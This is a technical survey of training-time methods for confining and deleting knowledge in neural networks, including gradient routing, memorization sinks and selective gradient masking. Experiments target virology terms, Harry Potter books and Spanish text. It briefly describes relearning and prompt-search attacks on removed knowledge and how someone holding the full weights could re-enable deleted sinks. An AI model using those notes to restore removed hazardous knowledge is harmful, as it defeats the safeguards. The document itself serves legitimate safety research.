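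Whether a gradient helps may also depend on its source. *Wiring Matters* (2026) describes a robot model with an auxiliary head, an extra output module that helps determine how to handle objects. Blocking that head's gradient raised average success on simulated tasks from 85.5 to 96.2 per cent. Without the block, the model did 7.6 points worse than one with no auxiliary head. The unblocked model still handled tasks with a unique object perfectly but became worse at using instructions to tell similar situations apart. Its auxiliary gradient came from a side task, whereas the gradient that helped in the other two studies came from the action loss.

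### What the blocked path leaves behind

A stop-gradient only prevents one loss from changing certain weights through one path. An insulated backbone still changes as it trains on its other data, and it may lose old knowledge. It also supplies the features the action expert uses, so it determines which errors remain for the expert to correct, as the detached weight b does in the two-weight network.

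Deleting the action expert would not change the backbone's text answers, because the backbone never reads from it. Much of the robot skill would also remain, because the backbone has learned to predict the same movements as tokens and could still output them, though more slowly and less precisely. Knowledge insulation controls which loss trains the backbone, but the backbone still learns the movements through its token-prediction loss.

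SimSiam has even less that could be deleted, because the same encoder weights process both sides of the comparison. Its stop-gradient changes what those weights learn but doesn't select which weights learn it. Neither design sorts examples by subject. In a language model, a fixed stop-gradient would block the same path for a text on gardening as for one on dangerous viruses. Confining only the virus text's updates to certain weights would require a mask that depends on the data.

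## Gradient routing, which directs chosen data to chosen parameters

Cloud and colleagues proposed such a mask in October 2024 and called the method gradient routing. A designer decides in advance which examples, or words within them, may update each part of the network.

Gradient masking predates gradient routing. PackNet, which Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik published in 2018, sets a trained network's least useful weights to zero and then trains only those weights on the next task, so that the network can learn several tasks without forgetting earlier ones. PackNet's algorithm picks the weights, whereas in gradient routing the designer picks them, so that they know where a capability will be and can delete it.

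### The routed derivative

In the method's weighted chain rule, the gradient of a value v is a sum over the later values u that it feeds into, with a weight α for each link and example:

routed ∂L/∂v = Σ_u α(v→u, example) · routed ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

Suppose v feeds two later values and each path contributes −1 to the gradient at v, so the ordinary gradient is −2. With weights of 1 and 0, the gradient becomes −1 because the second path is blocked. With weights of 1 and −0.75, it becomes −0.25 because the second path pushes v in the direction that raises the loss. The derivative at each later value u is also routed, so the weights multiply along a path.

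Weights placed only on the links that leave parameters act as a separate learning rate for each parameter and example. Cloud and colleagues mostly placed them on activations instead, by replacing an activation h with m·h + (1 − m)·detach(h). With h = 4 and m = −0.75, the two terms are −3 and 7, so the next layer still receives 4, but the gradient that flows back through h is multiplied by −0.75. Storing a weight for every link and example would take far too much memory, so they gave all the data in a class the same mask and applied it to only a few activations.

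### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses an input into a short code and a decoder reconstructs the input from it. Cloud and colleagues trained one with a 32-number code on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Gradients could reach the encoder only through one half of the code for digits 0 to 4, and only through the other half for digits 5 to 9. The decoder used the whole code for every digit. The researchers also penalised large values in the code and correlations between its halves.

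To find out what the half for digits 5 to 9 contained, they trained a new decoder on that half alone and measured its average error per pixel:

| How the autoencoder learned | Error on digits 0–4 | Error on digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Only digits 5–9, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only digits 5–9, penalty on large values | 0.27 | 0.11 |

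With routing, the new decoder could draw only the digits assigned to its half. This was hard to achieve because leaving digits out of the training data was not enough. The autoencoder in the third row never saw digits 0 to 4 but still encoded them well, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes.

The penalty on large values produced most of the separation without any routing. Routing without penalties failed, leaving the half with usable information about all ten digits or about none, depending on whether the two groups of digits had separate decoders.

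### One word in one dimension

The researchers next tried to choose where a language model would represent a concept. They trained a 20-layer transformer on ordinary text, but whenever the token to be predicted was "California", they let the gradient pass back through only the first entry of the residual stream vector at the outputs of layers 6 to 18.

A language model has an output vector for each token, and the more closely the stream's final vector matches that output vector, the higher the probability the model gives the token. The output vectors most closely aligned with the chosen dimension belonged to "California" and fragments of it, then to Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento. The 300 most closely aligned tokens were mostly places, with some apparently unrelated words such as "timeout" and "villain". The researchers also shifted the dimension by a fixed amount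 while the model wrote. Four of the five sample texts written with the shift mentioned California, compared with none of the five written without it. The remaining text written with the shift was about the nervous system.

Cloud and colleagues take this as a sign that routing one word also localised related words. But words with similar uses tend to have similar output vectors in any language model. If "California" lies along a particular dimension, "Oregon" will probably lie near it too, even if routing only chose the direction. The experiment shows that routing can control where a concept is represented, but it is weaker evidence that routing changed how the model groups concepts.

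### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues devised a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate to remove knowledge from a model. They tested it most thoroughly on a 28-million-parameter transformer trained on 400,000 simple children's stories written by a language model. The data to be forgotten were all the stories containing "tree", "forest" or "woodland", or their plurals.

To expand the model, they added 64 hidden units to the MLP in each of the first five blocks. They chose MLPs because earlier research had linked them to factual knowledge, and because routing to attention heads had hurt performance on the retain data more.

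Retain stories then updated the whole model as usual. On forget stories, the new units learned normally, but the researchers multiplied the gradient at the original units of those blocks by a factor that depended on the token. For "tree", which occurred only in forget stories, the factor was −0.75, so training pushed the original units to predict it less well. The factor was about 0.27 for "bird", which was about four times as common in forget stories as in other stories, and 0.99 for "mom".

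After training, they set the new units to zero and fine-tuned the model on 64 retain stories, usually for one or two steps, to repair some of the damage. In a control model with the same extra units but no routing, deleting those units had a negligible effect.

They compared the procedure with three alternatives. The first was data filtering, which meant training a new model without the forget stories. The second was based on the DEMix layers of Gururangan and colleagues. They replaced each MLP with a pair of experts, one for forget stories and one for everything else, and deleted the forget experts after training.

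The third was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a post-hoc method that Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it, RMU fine-tunes a finished model to push its internal representations of forget data towards a random vector, while keeping those of retain data close to the original. If z is a vector of activations at a chosen layer and z₀ is the same vector in the original model, the loss is the average of

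‖z(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖z(retain) − z₀(retain)‖²

Here u is a random vector of length 1. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), both u and the coefficient c are fixed in advance. Cloud and colleagues set c to 100 and α to 200, and trained only the down-projections of the first six blocks. This loss scrambles the layer's outputs for forget text, but it doesn't require the model's weights to lose the underlying knowledge.

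### When some of the labels are missing

Developers will never label all the dangerous text in a training set correctly. To simulate this, the researchers removed the labels from a random share of the forget stories and treated those stories as retain data. They trained at least five models for each setting. For each method, they measured how far the loss on forget stories rose, how much of the rise remained after a relearning test with 64 forget stories, and how well the model predicted retain stories.

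When every forget story had a label, RMU produced the highest loss on forget stories, but the relearning test reversed most of that increase. Filtering resisted relearning best. Expand, Route, Ablate ended with a higher forget loss than RMU after relearning, but it had also made the model worse in general, and the two were about equal once the researchers corrected for this. Applying RMU after Expand, Route, Ablate gave better results than either method alone. Alex Turner, who supervised the research, reported in an October 2024 talk that the routed model relearned the forget stories slightly better than a model that had never seen them, which suggests that deletion removed most but not all of the information.

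Expand, Route, Ablate did better than every alternative, including filtering, when labels were missing, both before and after relearning. Filtering removes only the labelled stories, so the new model still learns about trees from the unlabelled ones. DEMix did worst. Whenever coverage was below 100 per cent, deleting its forget experts made the model better at predicting forget stories.

Gradient routing's advantage over filtering may come partly from negative gradients, not only from where the knowledge ended up. At half coverage, "tree" sends −0.75 times the ordinary gradient through the original units in labelled forget stories and the full gradient in unlabelled ones. If the two gradients are otherwise similar, they average only 0.125 times the ordinary one. Filtering provides no negative gradient to counteract what the model learns from unlabelled stories.

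Cloud and colleagues similarly worried that the new and original units were working against each other on the routed tokens. Preliminary measurements suggested that this did not explain the result. Reversed gradients should have raised the loss most on the routed tokens. But compared with a model trained only on retain stories, the ablated model had a lower loss on the forget tokens they had routed and a higher loss on those they had not.

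The sample texts suggest that some of the ablated model's higher loss came from broken grammar rather than lost knowledge of trees. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the ablated model mentioned squirrels, branches and birds, but its sentences were ungrammatical: "The tall Chir, a tiny birds and a perfect to they all flew". A model trained without forget stories wrote fluently from the same opening, but treated the tree as a character called Bob, who goes to a shop for thread.

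The missing labels were also chosen at random. In practice, a classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, which may be less similar to the labelled ones.

### Twenty words about viruses

In a larger experiment, the researchers trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text and roughly half of a set of biology papers from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They labelled no documents and routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA", "COVID", "bacteria" and "vaccine", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight blocks.

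After training, they deleted these units and fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 passages of general text to restore it. They then ran a relearning test of 20 steps on two samples from the biology papers, and recorded the lowest loss on other papers from the set:

| Text | Loss before deletion | After deletion | After both rounds of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
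| Biology papers, without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

By the end, the loss had risen by 0.182 on the biology papers and by 0.032 on general text, equivalent to increases in perplexity of about 20 and 3 per cent. When the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, the loss on the papers had still risen by 0.171, so the model had also become worse at predicting the other tokens.

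Deletion alone, however, hurt the model's performance on general text more than on biology. The larger loss on biology, which would suggest removal, appeared only after retraining on thousands of varied passages of general text but only two biology samples, repeated many times. The model may have recovered less on biology because it had less biology data to retrain on.

The researchers accepted this criticism and retrained the ablated model on its original mixture of text, which included some of the biology papers. Across 12 runs with different data, the loss on general text returned almost to its old level, while the loss on the papers stayed about 0.1 higher. This is better evidence that some knowledge of biology had collected in the deleted units, though the effect is smaller. Without a comparison model that had never seen the papers, we can't tell what share of that knowledge was gone.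 A model with a slightly higher loss on scientific papers may also still be able to answer a dangerous question.

### Absorption

In several of these experiments, routing a small part of the relevant data seemed to localise more than that part. Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation they call absorption, which has three steps:

1. Routing some labelled data to a region creates features there that are useful for a broader range of text.
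2. When the model meets related text without a label, these features take part in the forward pass and reduce the prediction error.
3. Because the error is already smaller, the rest of the network gets less of a gradient to learn the same features.

They add that absorption may strengthen itself, since the unlabelled text can also train the features that absorb it.

The two-branch network y = a·x + b·x illustrates the mechanism. In this example, x is 1, the target is 2, both weights start at 0, and b is the removable region. Half of the forget examples are labelled. Labelled examples train only b, while unlabelled ones train both weights, so b learns twice as fast as a. When the error reaches zero, b is 1.33 and a is 0.67, so deleting b removes two thirds of the output. If b had trained on the labelled examples first, it would have reached 2, and the unlabelled examples would then have left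 a at 0.

DEMix prevents this because only one expert per layer runs for each text. In the small network, an unlabelled example would run through a alone. What b had learned could not reduce the error, so a would keep learning until it reached 2, and deleting b would remove nothing.

The difference was even greater in the story model. The forget experts learned only from labelled forget stories and could not use what the other experts had learned. The retain experts learned from all the other stories, a much larger set that included the unlabelled forget stories, and ended up predicting both kinds of story better. Gururangan and colleagues avoided this problem because all their training documents were labelled.

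The gridworld supplies another case in which a few labels went a long way. An agent learned to reach two kinds of square, one wanted and one unwanted, and when the researchers could observe which kind it had reached, they sent the gradient only to the expert for that kind. With only the expert for wanted squares switched on, the agent did about as well at 5 per cent oversight as ordinarily trained agents did with six times as much. (Ward and colleagues later took the idea to language models that learn by reinforcement.)

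None of these results isolates absorption. Similar words might have gathered around "California" anyway, and reversed gradients may have helped in the story model. Reversed gradients are less of a concern in the virology experiment, where the factor for the original units was −0.00000005, practically zero. The effect there reached words that the researchers had not routed, but they did not measure how much of it came from absorption. Shilov and colleagues later measured directly how much unlabelled knowledge ends up outside the designated parameters.

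### The price of separation

In the story experiments, the model predicted retain stories less well after Expand, Route, Ablate than after filtering or RMU, and it got worse as the researchers routed more data. Even when given an opening about a kind girl named Lily, the ablated model wrote some garbled sentences. Routing also markedly reduced the accuracy of an image classifier with 100 categories, whose features the researchers had split in two like the digit code. Later work on memorised text also objected that a strict mask keeps the shared units from learning useful general lessons.

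Results also depended heavily on the settings. A designer must choose which data to route, how many units to reserve and in which layers, what factor to apply elsewhere, and how strongly to penalise activations. Cloud and colleagues needed careful tuning to remove the forget data without too much harm to the rest, and acknowledged that this might be too expensive for larger models. They also failed to make the method work for fine-tuning, so a developer would have to commit to it before pretraining.

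In the language models, the mask for each token did not depend on context. This approach takes little work, but "virus" may refer to a computer program, and a dangerous passage may contain no word on the list. Some abilities may also be hard to separate because they share much of their processing. Virology depends on the same genetics and molecular biology as harmless medical research, so a model may well learn the two together.

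The team's later work reduced the damage by masking parameters instead of activations, and by occasionally switching off the removable region during pretraining so that the remaining parameters learn to work without it. Switching the region off conflicts with absorption when labels are missing. While the region is off, it cannot reduce the error on unlabelled forget text, so the remaining parameters learn that text themselves, as DEMix's retain experts did.

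## Memorization sinks, where dropout gives repeated text its own neurons

Dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training, keeps a network from depending on any particular neuron. If training instead switches on the same few neurons each time a given document appears, those neurons collect what is specific to that document, and a developer can remove the neurons after training.

### How ordinary dropout spreads knowledge

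A large network can overfit, meaning it learns accidental patterns in its training examples that do not hold for new ones. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) proposed dropout as a remedy. Dropout leaves out a random half of the network's hidden units for each training example.

In *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), each unit stays on with probability p, independently of the others, and each training example uses a new random selection. As with any forward gate, units that are off get no gradient. After training, all units are on, and multiplying their outgoing weights by p keeps the next layer's average input the same as during training.

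A unit cannot learn to correct the mistakes of one particular neighbour if that neighbour is often missing, so it has to learn a feature that helps alongside almost any selection of other units. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs all fifty people to play their parts. On a standard set of handwritten digits, they cite an error rate of 1.60 per cent for the best ordinary network without dropout, while their simplest network with dropout reached 1.35 per cent. A network with more than 65 million parameters, also using dropout but with a limit on the size of its weights, reached 0.95 per cent after training on only 60,000 images.

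The two-weight network y = a·x + b·x shows how dropout can affect a part that a developer hopes to delete. Let x be 1 and the target 2, and let dropout switch b off on a random half of the training steps. When b is off, the output is a, so a must be 2. When b is on, the output is a + b, so b must be 0. Training therefore puts everything the network learns into a, and deleting b neither damages the network nor removes anything it learned.

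The result changes if b is on every time this example appears and off only for other examples. Training then never requires a to fit the example alone, so b can keep part of the fit.

### Tying the mask to the example

Maini, Mozer and colleagues built such a mask for image classifiers in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) and called it example-tied dropout. They gave a random label to 10 per cent of the images in each of three data sets. A network can reproduce a wrong label only by memorising the image, so the wrong labels it reproduced were a clear measure of memorisation.

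They first looked for memorisation in networks trained without the mask. To change the prediction for a mislabelled image, they had to switch off 5.1 neurons on average, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. In convolutional layers, they counted a whole channel as one neuron. The neurons for mislabelled images were scattered over many layers, so removing a layer would not have cleanly removed the memorised labels.

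With example-tied dropout, a fixed share of the neurons in each layer is on for every image. Each image also has its own small set of the remaining neurons, which is on whenever that image comes up in training. After training, the researchers switched off all the neurons outside the shared group:

| Data set | Mislabelled images, before and after | Correctly labelled images, before and after | New images, before and after |
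|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

The figures for the mislabelled images are the rates at which the network gave the wrong label it had learned. All three data sets have ten classes, so guessing would match a random label about 10 per cent of the time. The lower rates suggest that the network now mostly gave the true class. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary dropout at a comparable rate still reproduced 99.5 per cent of the wrong labels, so the fixed assignment caused the reduction.

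Removing the neurons also lowered accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-10 photographs that kept their original labels. Maini and colleagues found that most of the photographs the network then got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled to begin with, so the network had probably memorised those too.

A random label is easy to isolate because it contradicts the rest of what the network has learned about the class. A news article that appears a hundred times in a training set is harder to isolate because it shares its grammar and vocabulary with other articles.

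### Why repeated text is harder to separate

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 simple children's stories, each seen once, and on 100 more stories repeated 128 times. In a second version, they attached a random string of tokens to each repeated story. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons most responsible for the memorised text, and switched those neurons off. Both methods damaged the model's general ability more when the memorised text was an ordinary story than when it included a random string.

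They also proved, for a simplified linear network, that training does not store a natural story separately even when a separate place is available. From suitable starting weights, gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Adding a change of size 1 in a new direction adds 1 to that sum. Spreading the same change evenly over four directions adds about 4 · (1/4)² = 1/4 if the existing weights are small. Reusing the directions that already serve general language therefore adds less to the sum, so training stores the story there, and deleting the story later disturbs those directions.

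### Two failures of strict gradient masking

If ordinary training mixes the two, a developer might try to separate them. Ghosal and colleagues divided the hidden units of every MLP into memory neurons and general neurons. They then masked gradients, as in gradient routing, so that repeated stories updated only the memory neurons and all other stories updated only the general neurons. The forward pass still used every neuron.

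Even with all its neurons on, this model predicted new stories markedly worse than an ordinarily trained one. Its general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories, which also teach grammar and plot. Switching off the memory neurons made its predictions on new stories even worse, and this damage grew as training went on. The model had come to depend on the memory neurons for stories that weren't repeated, even though only repeated stories had trained them.

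The researchers explain this dependence with a theorem about co-adaptation. In their linear network, a memory neuron learns one example and then stays fixed. It remains on for all later examples, and because those resemble the first, it adds something to each prediction. The general neurons learn from the remaining error, so they learn to offset this addition. Deleting the memory neuron leaves the offset in the general neurons, as happened with the detached weight b in the two-weight network.

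The theorem compares the model after deletion with one that never saw the memorised example. For an input x, their outputs differ by at least

N · γ · (1 − γ)^N · c² · ‖x‖

where N is the number of steps since the memory neuron last changed, γ is the learning rate, and c is the smallest similarity between any two examples. If some examples had nothing in common, c would be zero and the theorem would guarantee no difference. Ghosal and colleagues read the formula as predicting that dependence grows with further training, but the bound rises only until N reaches about 1/γ, which is 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and then shrinks towards zero. The theorem shows how co-adaptation arises. The evidence that it keeps growing comes from the experiment.

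### Neurons that are on for the same document every time

Their alternative, memorization sinks, controls which hidden units are on for each document instead of masking gradients. In each MLP, 70 per cent of the hidden units are shared and stay on for every document. The other 30 per cent form a pool of sinks. A document's identity determines which 30 per cent of the pool is on, so the same sinks are on every time the document appears. In this model, with 4,096 hidden units per MLP, about 2,870 units were shared, and each story used about 370 of the 1,230 sinks. There were far fewer sinks than stories, so many stories used each sink. After training, the researchers switched off the whole pool.

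The shared neurons train on every document, including the repeated ones, so they also learn the general patterns in repeated text. Each sink is inactive for much of the shared neurons' training, which discourages co-adaptation for the same reason ordinary dropout does.

But the shared neurons also receive the full gradient from each repeated story. Ghosal and colleagues argue that interference from other texts keeps these neurons from memorising it. Each time the model trains on a repeated story, the score it gives that story's next word rises. When it trains on other texts, in which a different word comes next, the score falls a little. The shared neurons retain patterns found in many texts because those texts keep reinforcing them, but they gradually lose the exact wording of one story because training on most other texts weakens it.

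The sinks avoid most of this wear. Suppose a story appears every 40 steps, each appearance adds 1 to its next word's score in both the shared neurons and the sinks, and every other text subtracts 0.02 from that score in whichever group is on. Between two appearances, the shared neurons lose 39 · 0.02 = 0.78 and keep 0.22. A sink is on for only about 30 per cent of the other texts, so it loses 0.23 and keeps 0.77. After ten appearances, the shared neurons have accumulated 2.2 and the sinks 7.7. As the sinks learn to predict the story, the error on it shrinks, so the shared neurons get a weaker gradient from it while the other texts continue to wear down their score.

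The researchers derive bounds with the same structure for a simplified layer. If the model sees the repeated text k times in N steps, the score of its next word is

in the shared neurons, at most γ · k · (1 − c_min) − γ · (N − k) · ε · c_min

in the sinks, at least γ · k · (1 − c_max) − γ · (N − k) · ρ · ε · c_max

Here ε measures how similar the neurons' activity is on other texts, treated as a single number, and ρ is the share of other texts for which the sinks are on. The constants c_min and c_max are the lowest and highest probabilities the model can give a word. The first term is what the neurons gain from the repeated text, and the second is what they lose to other texts. A small ρ protects the sinks from this loss. The derivation assumes that the repeated text's next word is never the right one in any other text, which makes the interference as consistent as possible.

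In an experiment that repeated one story every 40 steps, an ordinary model went through large cycles of learning and forgetting it. With sinks, the cycles were smaller and the loss on the story stayed lower during training.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* supports the account for repeated text but suggests that it may not extend to rare text. The study compared 32 memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data of an ordinary Pythia model with a billion parameters and 32 that occurred five times or fewer. Updates from other text worked against the memorised wording of the more frequent passages from about step 256 until the end of training, but had almost no effect on the rarer ones on average. If interference does not wear down rare passages, the shared neurons may keep them, and switching off the sinks would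 not remove them.

### How much memorisation the sinks removed

In the story experiment, an ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. When the model with sinks had its pool switched off after training, its loss on those stories was about two thirds that of a model that had not memorised them, so the shared neurons still held some of the memorised text. On new stories, this model did about as well as an ordinary one trained on the same data, and better than one trained without the repeated stories.

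Ghosal and colleagues then trained two larger models, one with 360 million parameters on a billion tokens and one with 1.7 billion parameters on two billion tokens. Most of the text came from a large general collection, and the rest was 5,000 children's stories that they repeated. This imitates how developers commonly repeat useful but scarce data without wanting the model to recite it. With ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of that gap at both sizes. On new stories, the models matched or outperformed a model that had seen each training story only once, so they kept the benefit of the repetition.

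Up to half of the gap remained, so a model might still reproduce some passages. The researchers did not test whether specially constructed prompts could extract the text, and left this for later work.

In the small models, the method worked best when 30 per cent of the pool was on for each document. At 70 per cent it broke down, presumably because each sink was then on for most other documents and was no longer protected from their updates. The sinks also reduced general ability more in smaller models.

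The method depends on recognising repeats of the same document. To test this, the researchers replaced a document's identity at random on some of its appearances. With 10 per cent of the identities wrong, the sinks still isolated the repeated text, but with 50 per cent wrong they largely failed. In the larger runs, a formula computed each identity from the document's exact tokens. A copy with a single changed word would therefore get a different identity and train different sinks, while both copies would train the shared neurons on the wording they have in common. The web contains many such near-copies, so a developer would first need a way to group them.

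### How far the objection to masking reaches

The strict-masking experiment is a severe test of gradient routing. The repeated and unrepeated stories were the same kind of text, so the model couldn't separate them by subject. Ghosal and colleagues also masked the gradients in both directions, whereas the original method let the retain stories train the whole model and repaired some of the damage with brief fine-tuning after deletion. Still, their results show that controlling which neurons receive a gradient doesn't guarantee that neurons can be deleted without harming the model.

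The co-adaptation theorem applies only when the memory neurons are on while the general ones train. Several later methods for removing whole subjects or behaviours avoid this condition for part of training. Shilov and colleagues switch the removable parameters off when the model trains on text labelled as harmless. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) sets which modules are on and which learn for each batch. Ward and colleagues add training steps with the removable part off, because otherwise nothing directly trains the output the model gives once that part is removed.

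On such steps, the general parameters cannot learn to offset the removable ones. This protection is incomplete when other text still uses both. Shilov and colleagues keep all parameters active for unlabelled text, which included three quarters of the harmless stories in one experiment, so their general parameters could still come to depend on the removable ones.

The other failure, slower general learning, does not depend on the forward pass. Any method that keeps labelled data from training the general parameters also keeps those parameters from learning the general skills the data could teach. How much this matters depends on the developer's aim. A developer who repeats good writing wants the model to learn from it, but one who isolates papers on dangerous viruses may accept losing some skill at scientific prose along with the virology.

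### Removing one source at a time

Switching off the whole pool removes what is specific to every document at once. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) keep the sinks in use after training and remove one source at a time. A source can be a document, a publisher's output or a cluster of texts on one subject. The source's identifier seeds a random number generator that picks its sinks, so the developer can recompute the mask when needed.

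They trained a billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, going through the collection seven times. Each MLP had 500 shared hidden units and a pool of 8,000 sinks, 100 of which were on for each article. So two articles have 1.25 sinks in common on average, and almost any two have very different combinations, even though each sink is on for about 75,000 articles.

When someone prompts the model, the software compares the prompt with each article and turns on the sinks of the most similar one. The operator can remove an article without further training by excluding its sinks, and the software then uses those of the next most similar article.

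The researchers tested the model's knowledge with fill-in-the-blank questions, each with a correct answer and several plausible wrong ones. They scored each question by a truth ratio:

truth ratio = P(correct)^(1/length) / average of P(wrong)^(1/length)

The exponents adjust for answer length. A ratio above 1 means that the model gives the correct answer a higher adjusted probability than a typical wrong one, and the researchers then count the fact as learned.

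They compared 200 facts that appeared in only one article with 200 that appeared in several. When the article's own sinks were excluded, the ratios mostly fell towards zero for the first group and hardly changed for the second. Some facts from the first group survived, but a model retrained without the article could also predict those, either from general knowledge or from similar articles. For all three kinds of fact, excluding the sinks gave about the same results as retraining. Two post-hoc methods that lower the probability of the article's text damaged knowledge from related articles about as fast as they removed the target.

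The isolation did not reduce the model's general ability. The model averaged 56.0 per cent on four standard tests of reasoning and science, while an ordinary transformer of the same size averaged 55.5 per cent. In smaller runs on a quarter of Wikipedia, increasing the overlap between articles' sinks let slightly more knowledge leak into the shared neurons. Raising the number of sinks per article from 50 to 250 increased the average truth ratio on facts found in one article from about 1 to 5.8, but did not consistently affect how well removal worked.

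### Attacks on a removed set of books

To test a larger source, Ghosal and colleagues trained another billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They grouped the web text into 5,000 clusters by subject and treated the books as one more cluster. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the web text alone.

With the books' sinks excluded, the model matched the comparison model in its loss on the books and on 200 questions about them. Given the first sentence of the series, it wrote about Hogwarts and Dudley with the sinks included, and about a city council meeting with them excluded.

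They then tested the removal with two attacks. An automated search for prompts that make the model reproduce passages from the books worked no better than on the model that had never seen them. When they retrained the model on part of the books, its loss on the rest fell about as fast as the comparison model's, whereas ten steps undid one of the post-hoc methods.

However, all these tests kept the books' sinks in the weights and only switched them off when the model ran. Anyone who obtained the full weights and the source's identifier could recompute the mask and turn the sinks back on. An operator can prevent this by permanently setting the source's sinks to zero, but other sources use them too. At the Wikipedia settings, removing 100 random articles this way would erase about 72 per cent of the pool. A developer can therefore handle many removal requests by switching off sinks on its own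 servers, but could make only a few permanent deletions in a model with public weights.

The developer must also choose the sources before training. The paper leaves open how to handle a request that matches none of them or draws on several, and how to handle further training that might blur the separation.

To remove dangerous knowledge such as virology, a developer would have to treat all the dangerous papers as one source with a single identifier, as the researchers did with the books. The design is meant to keep facts that appear in many documents, and most virology appears in many papers, so if every paper had its own identifier, removing one would leave the subject almost intact. As with DEMix, papers that the developer failed to label would run without the virology sinks, so the shared neurons would learn what those papers have in common. The researchers did not test their source-based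 design with wrong labels.

### Letting a router choose the block

*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026), a workshop paper, describes clustered gradient routing, which combines automatic grouping with gradient masks. An algorithm first groups the training data by meaning, without labels. The researchers then divide the model's parameters into separate blocks and train a small router to choose which block gets the main gradient update for each group. The forward pass uses every block for every text.

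Removing a training example involves freezing the router and applying an existing post-hoc unlearning method only to the block associated with the example's group. In tests on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts, and MUSE, which evaluates unlearning in six ways, the models consistently kept more of their general usefulness than with other unlearning methods, while forgetting and the remaining privacy risk were about the same.

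The blocks are also less separate than sinks. Each group mainly trains one block, but other blocks may learn from it too, and a block holds everything from the groups assigned to it. Since all the blocks are active throughout training, they can co-adapt as the theorem describes. Deleting a whole block could therefore harm unrelated abilities. The method avoids this by adjusting the block's weights instead.

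## Selective gradient masking, tested on Spanish stories and Wikipedia biology

A developer who wants to remove a whole subject from a model will have reliable labels for only some of the training text. A classifier may label one article as being about viruses and another as being about football with high confidence, but label a third article with low confidence. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published selective gradient masking, a version of gradient routing with a separate rule for each of these cases.

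### A rule for each kind of text

The method reserves a few attention heads and MLP hidden units in every block for the unwanted subject. The weights into and out of them are the forget parameters, and the rest of the network's parameters are the retain parameters. After training, the developer sets the forget parameters to zero.

| Training text | Forward pass | Forget parameters | Retain parameters |
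|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Everything on | Learn | Gradient set to zero |
| Labelled retain | Forget parameters off | No gradient | Learn |
| Unlabelled | Everything on | Learn | Learn |

The forget parameters are off for labelled retain text to limit the co-adaptation that Ghosal and colleagues found under strict masking. They are on for unlabelled text so that absorption can occur. The method needs few retain labels, and in the two main experiments only 25 and 10 per cent of the harmless text had one.

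Cloud and colleagues masked activations. This changes what earlier layers learn, and forget text can still update the output matrices, which write a layer's results back to the residual stream. Selective gradient masking avoids both problems by masking parameter gradients instead. Forget text then updates only the forget parameters, which get exactly the gradient that ordinary training would give them.

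### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

For the first test, Shilov and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku translate all of them into Spanish. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on both versions, 1.2 billion tokens in total, and treated the Spanish as forget data. The forget parameters were one attention head and 64 hidden units in each block. Because Spanish contains many tokens that the English stories lack, the researchers made an exception and let Spanish text update the token embeddings too.

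The researchers knew the language of every story, so they could simulate a classifier that misses some of the Spanish ones. They did this by moving a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data, which already held three quarters of the English stories. For comparison, they trained other models with data filtering, removing the stories labelled as Spanish and keeping the rest.

Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to certain tokens, which raises the loss even if the model has lost no knowledge. The researchers corrected for this by training one number per token in the vocabulary, which raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount in every context. They also applied this calibration to the filtered models.

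At every tested rate of missing labels, selective gradient masking left the model worse at Spanish than filtering did. It also outperformed the original gradient routing, with a higher loss on Spanish and a lower one on English. When 1 per cent of the Spanish had no label, the model ended up almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any.

The masked model was also somewhat worse at English, about as good as the filtered model was after 80 per cent of its training. A generally weaker model would be worse at Spanish too, so the researchers used earlier checkpoints of the filtered model to compare the two methods at equal English loss. The masked model still had the higher loss on Spanish.

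A real classifier also makes the opposite mistake and flags harmless text. Filtering discards this text, whereas masking lets it train the forget parameters. Across the full range of both kinds of error, masking removed more Spanish than filtering unless the classifier flagged every Spanish story. The advantage was largest when the classifier flagged between 40 and 80 per cent of them. Masking usually reduced English performance somewhat, but the reduction was smaller when the classifier was worse.

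Two languages are easy to separate because they share far fewer words than virology and medicine do. Every Spanish story is a translation of an English one, so the experiment removed a language but not the stories' content.

### How much Spanish leaked

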